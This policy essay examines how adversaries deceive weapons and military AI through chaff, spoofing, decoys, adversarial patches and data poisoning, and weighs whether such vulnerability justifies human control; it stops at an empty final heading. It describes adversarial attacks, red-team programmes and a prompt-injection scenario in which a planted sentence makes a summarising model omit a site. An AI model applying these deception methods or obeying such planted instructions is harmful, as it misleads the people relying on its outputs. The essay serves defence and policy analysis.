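# Spoofing, Robustness and the Case for Human Control in Military AI Policy

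## The policy documents and the ways an adversary can mislead a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. It relies on data such as radar returns, camera images, navigation signals and sometimes messages from a distant headquarters. An opponent can corrupt that data by drowning out a signal, faking one, breaking into the software, or placing something that resembles a target in front of the sensor. Governments, NATO, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and delegates to United Nations talks in Geneva have raised this risk in documents on military artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them cite it as a reason for keeping people in control of decisions to use force. Others draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that a weapon that has to wait for its operator is of little use if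 an enemy can jam the radio link between them.

The basic problem predates machine learning. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi-occupied Faylakah Island. The frigate USS Jarrett, which was accompanying her, carried a Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun that uses radar to find and shoot at incoming missiles. The gun was in automatic engagement mode when Missouri fired chaff, thin metal strips that confuse radar-guided missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Phalanx fired a quick burst at the chaff and hit Missouri, two to three miles away. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck her. One went through a guest berth and the others bounced off. There were no casualties.

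Accounts differ on the cause. The department's investigators place the incident during an Iraqi missile attack and write that the gun "malfunctioned" for an unexplained reason. The defence news site TWZ places it later that day, during a false alarm that began when smoke from a burning oil well led a British destroyer to warn of another missile. In TWZ's account, the gun locked on to the chaff. If so, it may not have malfunctioned, since chaff is designed to look like a target to a radar. The ship's official history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, covers the missile attack but omits the friendly fire.

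Missouri's chaff came from the gun's own side, but in the Falklands War of 1982 missiles met chaff fired by their opponent, with far worse results. On 25 May two Argentine aircraft launched Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) reconstructs the engagement from ships' logs, declassified reports and witnesses' recollections. Brooks, a former officer of the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, concludes that the pilots probably aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, and the missiles flew through it, lost whatever lock they had, and began to search again. Hermes was ahead of them, bow-on and trailing chaff of her own. Atlantic Conveyor was also ahead, with no chaff launchers, and was turning her side towards the missiles on an order from Hermes that Brooks suspects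 was a miscommunication. The container ship burned and twelve people died. Some of this account rests on memories several decades old, but the British government's secret briefing of 1982 and the admiral's memoirs both support its key point, that the missiles searched for a new target after passing Ambuscade's chaff.

### Degrees of autonomy and formulas for human control

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the debate uses American terms, and the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the three most important classes.

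An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The current directive uses "operator" where the 2012 edition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion seems to change little.

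Under these definitions, Jarrett's Phalanx is an operator-supervised weapon, assuming the ship's crew could override it. The Exocet is harder to classify. The department counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The Argentine pilots chose a ship, so their missiles seem semi-autonomous, but the missiles eventually selected a ship that, according to Brooks's reconstruction, no pilot had chosen. The classes describe how designers and commanders intend a weapon to behave, and a decoy can make it behave differently.

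Policy also moves weapons between classes without changing their hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator. In 2023, however, the company's chief executive said that operators in the field still made the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice.

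"Human in the loop" describes where a person stands in the sequence from detection to firing, though people often treat it as a synonym for other phrases about the human role. The Congressional Research Service matches it to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones.

The American policy standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not fix a human's place in the loop. The Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise this judgment in every weapon its directive covers, including fully autonomous ones. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.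 Judgment refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and a commander could make all of those decisions before launch.

Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". This sounds stricter than "human judgment", because control suggests some power over what the weapon does, while judgment may stop at the decision to send it. But "meaningful human control" also lacks an agreed definition, and Just Security considers the two phrases equally ambiguous. "Human control", with no adjective, is a convenient general term for all such phrases.

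### Ways to mislead a weapon

The Department of Defense defines a weapon's "failure" broadly. Its list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The department does not define the last three, which act on different parts of the weapon.

Jamming blocks or drowns out the signals that a system needs. It can cut the link to the operator, block the weapon's satellite navigation, or overwhelm a radar. It mainly deprives the weapon of information, and a designer can at least make the weapon able to detect that loss.

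Spoofing means feeding a system false signals or data that it processes as real. A counterfeit satellite signal shifts a weapon's estimate of its position, and a false radar echo makes a ship appear on the radar where there is none. Spoofing can be harder to detect than jamming because every component may appear to be working.

A decoy is a physical object or material that resembles a target to a sensor, such as a flare, a dummy tank or a cloud of chaff. It acts on the sensor and on the part of the software that decides whether a reading is a target. By 1982, navies had worked out in some detail how to use decoys. Brooks distinguishes between "distraction" and "seduction" chaff. Ambuscade fired distraction chaff to give the missiles other things to lock on to. Hermes let seduction chaff drift astern, which is meant to draw a missile away from a ship it has already found.

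Intrusion means unauthorised access to a system's software, hardware or network, including tampering through a supplier before the weapon reaches its user. Conventional cybersecurity guards against intrusion but may do nothing to stop a decoy or a false signal, which needs no such access.

Two further methods work against weapons that use machine learning, which is software that derives its rules for recognising things from large sets of examples. An adversarial input is an image, signal or object that someone has made or altered so that the software gets it wrong. It takes effect while the weapon is in use, and the attacker never needs to touch the weapon. Data poisoning corrupts the training examples, so the software has already learned something false when the weapon arrives. Ordinary trials may miss the fault if it appears only in rare conditions.

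These categories sometimes overlap. A painted panel that leads a model to classify a lorry as a missile launcher is both a decoy and an adversarial input. The resulting errors fall into two broad kinds. The weapon either fails to attack a real target, which is a military loss, or attacks something its commanders and operators did not intend to target, which the US military calls an unintended engagement. Robustness is the ability to keep performing adequately when conditions change. When an opponent chooses the conditions, the usual term is adversarial robustness.

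### The documents and their legal force

The texts that discuss these dangers differ greatly in legal force. The relevant treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), binds the states that join it, and states have discussed autonomous weapons under it in Geneva since 2014. It has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon but none on autonomous weapons, and so no rule on their robustness. A review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 did not change this. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, records that the Swiss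 foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that binds the Department of Defense, including the military services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. An official who ignores it disobeys a superior, and senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon that falls short of it. But the department can rewrite the directive. The 2023 edition cancelled the 2012 one, and in 2026 the White House ordered a further review and update within 90 days. Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this requirement doesn't give legislators the power to block a change.

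Principles and declarations have no enforcement behind them, though if a government breaks a pledge it has endorsed, other governments can protest. The US State Department issued one such text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in November 2023. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI are also pledges, as are the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. British, French and Australian defence bodies have published their own guidance, some of it direction to staff and some only advice. The ICRC, which promotes and interprets the law of war, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) produce analysis and recommendations that diplomats draw on but that bind nobody.

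| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Whom it binds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States parties | 1980; talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 | 128 states parties | Treaty, with no protocol on autonomous weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | 2012, reissued 2023 | The department's own organisations | Internal order |
| Principles of responsible use for AI | NATO | 2021 | No one in law; allies have committed themselves | Political pledge |
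| Political Declaration | US State Department | November 2023 | No one in law; 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024 | Political pledge |
| REAIM summit documents | Participating states | From 2023 | No one in law; endorsing states give their word | Political pledge |
| British, French and Australian guidance | Defence ministries and advisory bodies | From 2021 | At most, each ministry's own staff | Guidance |
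| Position and papers on autonomous weapons | ICRC | Position of 2021 | No one | Analysis and recommendation |
| Research papers | UNIDIR | From 2014 | No one | Analysis |

Each of these documents should be judged by whether it sets a requirement that a weapon could fail, whatever its legal standing. A binding order can contain an aim too loose for any weapon to fall short of, while a voluntary pledge could contain a numerical limit. To test the gun aboard Jarrett, an officer could release a stated number of chaff clouds at stated distances, count how often the gun fired at them, and reject it above a stated rate. Directive 3000.09 calls for testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". That phrase alone gives the officer nothing to count. Much therefore depends on whether someone at a lower level decides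 which countermeasures to try, how many errors are too many, and what happens to a weapon that makes them.

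## Breaking into a system and deceiving it are different problems

Nobody broke into the Phalanx gun aboard USS Jarrett. If chaff from USS Missouri did fool the gun, a security inspection that morning could have found nothing wrong with it.

Cybersecurity has three traditional goals. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, integrity means preventing improper changes to data or software, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Engineers pursue all three largely by controlling access. They require passwords, encrypt messages, check that software carries its maker's digital signature, and log who did what. A weapon's camera or radar can't restrict its input this way, because to detect an enemy it has to accept whatever light or radio energy reaches it.

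The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the two problems separately. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the computers and networks that host a model to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, and notes that many AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds. The taxonomy calls the use of an adversarial input against a finished model "evasion" and classes it as a violation of integrity. Integrity has a wider meaning here than in ordinary security, because an evasion attack can make a system work against its intended objectives without altering any files.

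### How adversarial inputs arise

A classifier turns an input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and combines them into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the combination until the model labels the training examples correctly. This process doesn't require the model to rely on the features a person would use, which Vassilev and colleagues give as one possible reason adversarial inputs exist. An opponent can look for a change that shifts the score a lot but leaves the object recognisable to a person.

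Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An ordinary test averages the loss over many inputs. Against an opponent, the relevant quantity for each input is the largest loss over all permitted changes:

worst-case loss = max over all δ in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes that the opponent is able to make.

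An invented example shows how much the average and the worst case can differ. A simple model takes 100 sensor readings, each around 0.5. It multiplies half of them by 0.1 and the other half by −0.1, then adds the results. A total above zero means "missile launcher" and a total below zero means "lorry". One lorry scores −0.3, so the model gets it right. The loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

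If an opponent can shift each reading by up to 0.05, the most damaging choice is to raise every reading that has a positive weight and lower every reading that has a negative one. Each shift adds 0.005 to the score, so 100 of them add 0.5. The lorry now scores 0.2, the model labels it a missile launcher, and the worst-case loss is 1. If random noise moved each reading up or down by 0.05, the shifts would mostly cancel out. The model would then make this mistake less than once in a billion trials, so a tester who tried only random noise would pass it.

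The result depends on which changes Δ permits. With shifts of at most 0.02, the score can rise only to −0.1 and no permitted change fools the model, so a claim that a model is robust means little until someone states which changes it covers. Specifying them is hard on a battlefield, where an enemy can repaint or cover a vehicle, tow a dummy or fire chaff. Much of the research uses a simpler Δ. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warn that studies often assume an attacker can adjust individual pixels, which may be unrealistic.

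The formula gives the worst that an opponent could do, but real attackers may need only much cruder changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change.

### Access, detection, repair and testing

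An intruder has to gain access to a system, but someone using a decoy only has to place it where the sensor is pointing. US law happens to reflect this difference. Several provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, depend on "unauthorized access", and Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI don't involve any.

Intrusions are often hard to detect, but they tend to leave traces, such as an altered file or a login at an odd hour. An adversarial input may leave only a sensor reading in the weapon's records that looks much like those before and after it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, and an earlier study that got past ten proposed detection methods. It can also be unclear what should count as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose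 sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system. Armies have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because camouflage is routine and no security team could log every use of it as an incident.

Software flaws are usually fixed with a patch, often a small change to the code. A model's weakness comes from the interaction of its training data with the training method, so there is no faulty line to correct. Musser and colleagues write that a fix may require retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible. One of the better defences, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean data. If the model is part of a weapon, the old trial results may no longer apply after retraining, because the retrained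 model is in effect a new one.

A passed test is also weaker evidence of security for a model than for conventional software, although the difference is smaller than it first appears. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, while Vassilev and colleagues say that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. But whole software systems don't come with such proofs either. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI models attack and repair software in five private test environments. In 92 of 524 test intervals after a defender had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded. The intervals were not independent, so this isn't a general failure rate, but it does show that surviving one attack is poor evidence of surviving the next.

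The record is worse for machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each. Some techniques, such as randomised smoothing, do give guarantees. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the result, though typically only for some inputs. Such a certificate wouldn't cover a dummy tank, because a dummy tank is far more than a small change to an image of something else.

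### Cases that involve both problems

A false satellite-navigation signal arrives through an open antenna and requires no intrusion. It also works on receivers that don't use machine learning, because they calculate correctly from false timings. Standard cryptography still helps a great deal, since the operator of a navigation satellite can encrypt or sign its signal so that a suitable receiver can reject forgeries. This does nothing for receivers that rely on unprotected civilian signals, and an opponent can rebroadcast genuine signals after a delay with the signature intact. The case suggests that protection depends largely on whether an input can carry proof of its origin. That is possible only when the sender wants the receiver to trust it, so a radar echo from an enemy tank can't be authenticated this way.

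Poisoned training data from a supplier starts as a security problem. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) treats the integrity of AI data as a matter of data security and recommends measures such as encryption. These can stop someone from altering the data on its way to the developer, but they can't show that the data was true when the supplier signed it. Many large datasets are also lists of links to other people's servers, so no single organisation controls the contents. Security tools are much less useful once training is over. Vassilev and colleagues note that a buyer may be unable to audit a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the way they could audit open-source code. They also cite theoretical work on hidden faults that no test could detect, though it is unproven whether anyone could plant these in practice.

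Stealing a model is a breach of confidentiality, which cybersecurity exists to prevent. Using the stolen copy to deceive the weapon is a different problem. An opponent can test decoys against the copy until one works, then put it in a field. The weapon's own network shows no sign of this, and changing every password after the theft doesn't help. Protecting the model is still worthwhile, but secrecy is a limited defence because an attacker may not need the original. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model and design adversarial inputs against it. These inputs often work on the original too, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. For the same reason, retraining after a theft may not make the thief's decoys useless.

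Instructions planted in text are the hardest case to classify as either a break-in or a deception. Suppose a language model summarises captured documents for a targeting staff, and one document contains a sentence telling the model to leave out a certain site. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and many compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation and prevent the attack. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between its owner's instructions and a stranger's sentence. David C thinks the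 flaw may never be fully fixed.

The attacker in this case doesn't break into the system but may still end up using its privileges, as an intruder would. The most promising remedies also come from conventional security. David C recommends fixed limits, set outside the model, on what the system can do, and endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under that rule, software that reads captured documents could not edit a target list, but it could still produce a misleading summary that a person might act on.

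### Can one security process cover both?

Policy texts often put the two problems under one heading. One of the guiding principles from the Geneva talks lists "data spoofing" beside hacking as a matter for cybersecurity. This could mean forged messages on a network, which cryptography can stop, or false scenes in front of a sensor, which it can't. Technical writing has the same ambiguity. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. That definition seems to include decoys, since they are intentional attacks, but the recommended defences are mostly measures like cryptography and authentication, which would not make a decoy less effective. An official who reads "secure against hacking and spoofing" might therefore encrypt the data links and assume the system is protected against decoys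 too.

Defenders of a single process can fairly reply that security has always had to absorb new kinds of attack. Musser and colleagues list the differences between AI flaws and software flaws, but their workshop participants did not think these justified separate procedures. They preferred to extend the existing ones, but warned against giving the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats attack testing of AI as part of the testing that security teams already do, and notes that conventional systems also have some long-lived flaws that nobody can patch. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes extending such tests, which traditionally look for compromised resources such as accounts or servers, to include cases in which an adversary makes the system violate its operational objectives. A gun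 tricked into firing at chaff would fail such a test even if its software were intact.

The reply is right that one office can run both kinds of test. But it holds only if the office actually runs the deception test, and commercial practice gives some reason to doubt that it would. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, found that 82% of them had no policy specific to AI. Some of these vendors may have judged their general policy adequate, but others may not have considered the question.

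Recent official attempts are mostly unfinished or general. *SAFE-AI*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, helps organisations choose standard security controls with adversarial inputs and poisoning in mind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".) The project will draw on the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is encouraging, but its stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. So far it has produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the class that includes image classifiers.

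The most important guidance for weapons is the US Department of Defense's (DoD, 2025) *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which covers every AI system the department operates and includes a passage on weapons. One table lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, misconfiguration, broken authentication and "chaff data", which here means junk input rather than metal strips. A single paragraph lists the countermeasures for all 23, which are configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Monitoring might reveal that something has gone wrong, but none of these measures would stop a model from mistaking a painted lorry for a missile launcher. A longer list of controls includes input validation, but this normally means checking that data has an acceptable form, and a picture of a painted lorry would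 pass.

DoD's guide calls for testing AI in realistic contested environments, in a passage on supply-chain threats, and refers weapon developers to Directive 3000.09, which also requires tests against enemy countermeasures. But the guide sets no performance standard, and it states that the officials who authorise systems "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. It also lets DoD's organisations choose how to meet the department's cybersecurity requirements. A weapon could therefore receive its cybersecurity authorisation without anyone in that process having established how it behaves when it faces a decoy. For a single process to cover both intrusion and deception, someone in it would need the expertise to test the weapon against decoys and the authority to withhold approval if it fails.

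## The argument from adversarial vulnerability to human control

If decoys can fool a weapon, its makers should test it against decoys. It takes several more steps to show that a person should control it:

1. Opponents can make the software in a weapon err.
2. Testing can't rule such errors out.
3. The errors can be grave, and every copy of the weapon may make the same one.
4. A human would catch the errors or limit the damage.
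5. Therefore humans must keep control of decisions to use force.

Scharre (2016) gave the fullest early statement of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He leaves law and ethics aside, assumes that an autonomous weapon works lawfully under most conditions, and examines what happens when it fails.

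Scharre's main concept is damage potential, the harm a system could do before a human could correct it. This depends on the weapon's armament, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long a person takes to notice a fault and act. Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same target-seeking sensor. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones, only one of which needs human approval for each target. If the sensor mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, a HARM could hit one only if it happened to be in the missile's narrow view, but a Harpy could hit one anywhere in its search area. The drone that needs approval might fire one bad shot before its controller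 stopped it, while the other could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

The argument is therefore more about the size of failures than their frequency. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might err less often than a human-controlled one and still be more dangerous. Besides enemy action, Scharre identifies software bugs, unexpected surroundings and operators' mistakes as sources of failure. He borrows Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, small faults will eventually combine into a serious failure, however careful the designers are. An opponent makes this worse by looking for the faults. If premise 1 were false, Scharre would still have a case for human control, though a weaker one.

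### Can opponents make the software err?

Weapons can be deceived without anyone tampering with their electronics, and have been for decades. In 1982, for example, chaff diverted Exocet missiles. It is less clear whether machine learning has made weapons easier to deceive.

Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image-recognition networks identified patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), pointed to an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

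Most physical tests, however, took place at fairly short range, while many weapons view their targets from the air. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) notes that the few earlier attacks on overhead images had been purely digital. It tested printed patterns, known as adversarial patches, placed on car roofs or on the ground nearby to hide the cars from a detector overhead. A printed patch has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, so designers often optimise it over many simulated versions of the scene, a method that *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes. *CBA* (2023) still called physical attacks on aerial detection scarce.

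The main challenge to this research comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an American force using AI to search surveillance data for a valuable enemy asset, and asked how easily the enemy could hide it.

The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. It used a small image classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary test images correctly. An attacker with a complete copy of the model cut this to 8%. An attacker who had to collect their own training data, and who guessed the model's structure wrongly, still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, although these attackers could alter every pixel of an image, which is unrealistic.

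The researchers then tested printed patches in the desert. A drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet, with patches on the vehicle or on the ground along its route, and the researchers ran three detection models on the footage. The patches' designers had full knowledge of all three models. The patches had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but the printed versions were much less effective. At 100 feet they caused models to mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer pick out the pattern and the effect stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate.

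They add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the software would recognise the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. But as they acknowledge in a note, this calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a patch that defeats the software in one will probably defeat it in the next. The vehicle might stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds and then be visible for a while.

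Sophisticated attacks also had little advantage in the study's other tests. On radar images, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the model on such images brought it back to 56. Software correctly identified speakers in Mandarin recordings 82% of the time. An adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, though the attack was designed for transcription software. Adding static lowered accuracy to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%.

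Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller risk to American forces than academic work implies. This weakens premise 1 less than it may seem to. Part of their reasoning is that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective, but those methods also mislead weapons. The study also leaves out decoys, which are more likely than hidden vehicles to cause an unintended engagement. A printed patch may not work against a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, but a small attack drone diving at a vehicle has to pass through the heights at which RAND's patches had some effect.

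More recent work supports RAND's doubts about whether attacks designed on a computer will work in the field. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested digitally designed patches by printing them and trying them outdoors, and found that simulating weather during the design did not necessarily make them more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find it more practical to attack the AI through the network than to compute an adversarial input.

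DARPA has run two programmes on the subject. According to DARPA's web page *GARD*, the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), sought defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones worked only against particular attacks. Its researchers released a testbed, a software toolbox and a dataset for studying printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the programme was about to end and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, gave the example of a sticker that might make software mistake a tank for a school bus, though mistaking a school bus for a tank would be worse.

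The second programme, SABER, is meant to find out how well such attacks work on a battlefield. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, states that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to systems in the field were unknown. SABER consists mainly of two nine-month exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, using physical objects, electronic warfare and hacking as well as adversarial inputs. In the first exercise it tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. One score measures the red team's effectiveness:

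*R* = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed when not attacked. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights θ add up to 1. The red team must raise *R* by 20% by the third of four experiments and aims to raise it by 40% by the fourth.

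A red team could therefore improve its score by making the same attack faster and cheaper, even if the vehicle slowed down no further. The score also includes no threshold that the vehicle could fail. SABER may show how far premise 1 holds in the field, but it is not an acceptance test. Kitware, an American software company, has a $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks. The programme should run into 2027, since DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives a length of 24 months and a proposal deadline of May 2025.

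### Rare errors and shared errors

Few people dispute premise 2. A weapon can meet more combinations of conditions than any test programme can try, and the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) accepts that the US Air Force can't test for every potential cyber threat. But the premise doesn't prove much by itself, because no test rules out errors by soldiers or ordinary missiles either. It matters if the errors that testing misses are unusually bad, which is premise 3.

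Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the war. But 60 batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had perhaps millions of chances to make such a mistake. Even a weapon that attacked a friendly aircraft in only one encounter out of 10,000 would do so 200 times in two million encounters.

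Copies of a weapon also share software, so they can share a flaw. Suppose an army sends out 100 identical weapons, each with a 1% chance of attacking one wrong target during the mission. The errors might be independent, perhaps because they come from random faults in individual sensors. Or they might all come from a single flaw, with a 1% chance that the enemy has found a decoy that triggers it and has put one in front of every weapon.

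| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 10 or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | 1% |

Both fleets have the same average error rate, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would grade them equally. The fleet with the shared flaw would usually look better, because 99 missions out of 100 would go perfectly, but on the remaining mission every weapon would attack the wrong target. The 1% is also a misleading forecast against an opponent. Once the enemy has a decoy that works, it can reuse it, and the chance of failure on the next mission is close to 100% until the army notices.

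Real fleets fall between the two columns. Light, distance and viewing angle differ from one weapon to the next, and RAND's patches were very sensitive to such differences. The enemy would also have to get a decoy in front of each weapon.

Scharre contrasts machines with people, who vary so much that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. This variation is an advantage, but people with the same training and displays can share errors too. For example, Scharre's own account of the Patriot describes how, after the war, an Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for a culture of "trusting the system without question".

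### What the human is supposed to add

Premise 4 claims both that a human will catch an error before the weapon fires and that a human will keep it from recurring. The Patriot's record supports only the second claim. The battery that mistook the Tornado for a missile needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. In the other incident, an operator responded to a false missile track by bringing the battery to readiness, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would then fire. Scharre argues that the crews could at least halt their systems afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft.

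People sometimes catch errors in time. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a missile towards a supposed radar site in Serbia when the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. They steered the missile into an empty field with seconds to spare. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer's report of five incoming American missiles, reasoning that a real first strike would be larger. Scharre cites both cases, though neither involved deception by an enemy.

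The F-15E's crew and Petrov both took account of something the machine didn't. Premise 4 assumes that operators will generally be able to do this. To do so, they need information the enemy hasn't corrupted, time to consider it, and enough confidence to overrule the machine. Whether they will have that confidence is especially disputed, because people tend to trust automation too readily, as the Patriot's operators did.

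How much a person helps also depends on the kind of deception. Adversarial patches exploit quirks of software, and a person looking at the same picture would usually see a vehicle with an odd pattern on it. In RAND's audio test, the slower sampling rate confused the software, but listeners noticed no change. But a good dummy tank can deceive people too, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy's transmitters could put false information into radar images that would fool both analysts and AI. This creates some tension between premises 1 and 4, because printed patches, which people should see through easily, are hard to use in the field, and some of the more practical deceptions also work on people.

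An enemy can also overwhelm the human reviewers. In RAND's scenario, people confirm each detection, and the study warns that decoys could produce too many false detections for them to handle.

### Four conclusions from the same premises

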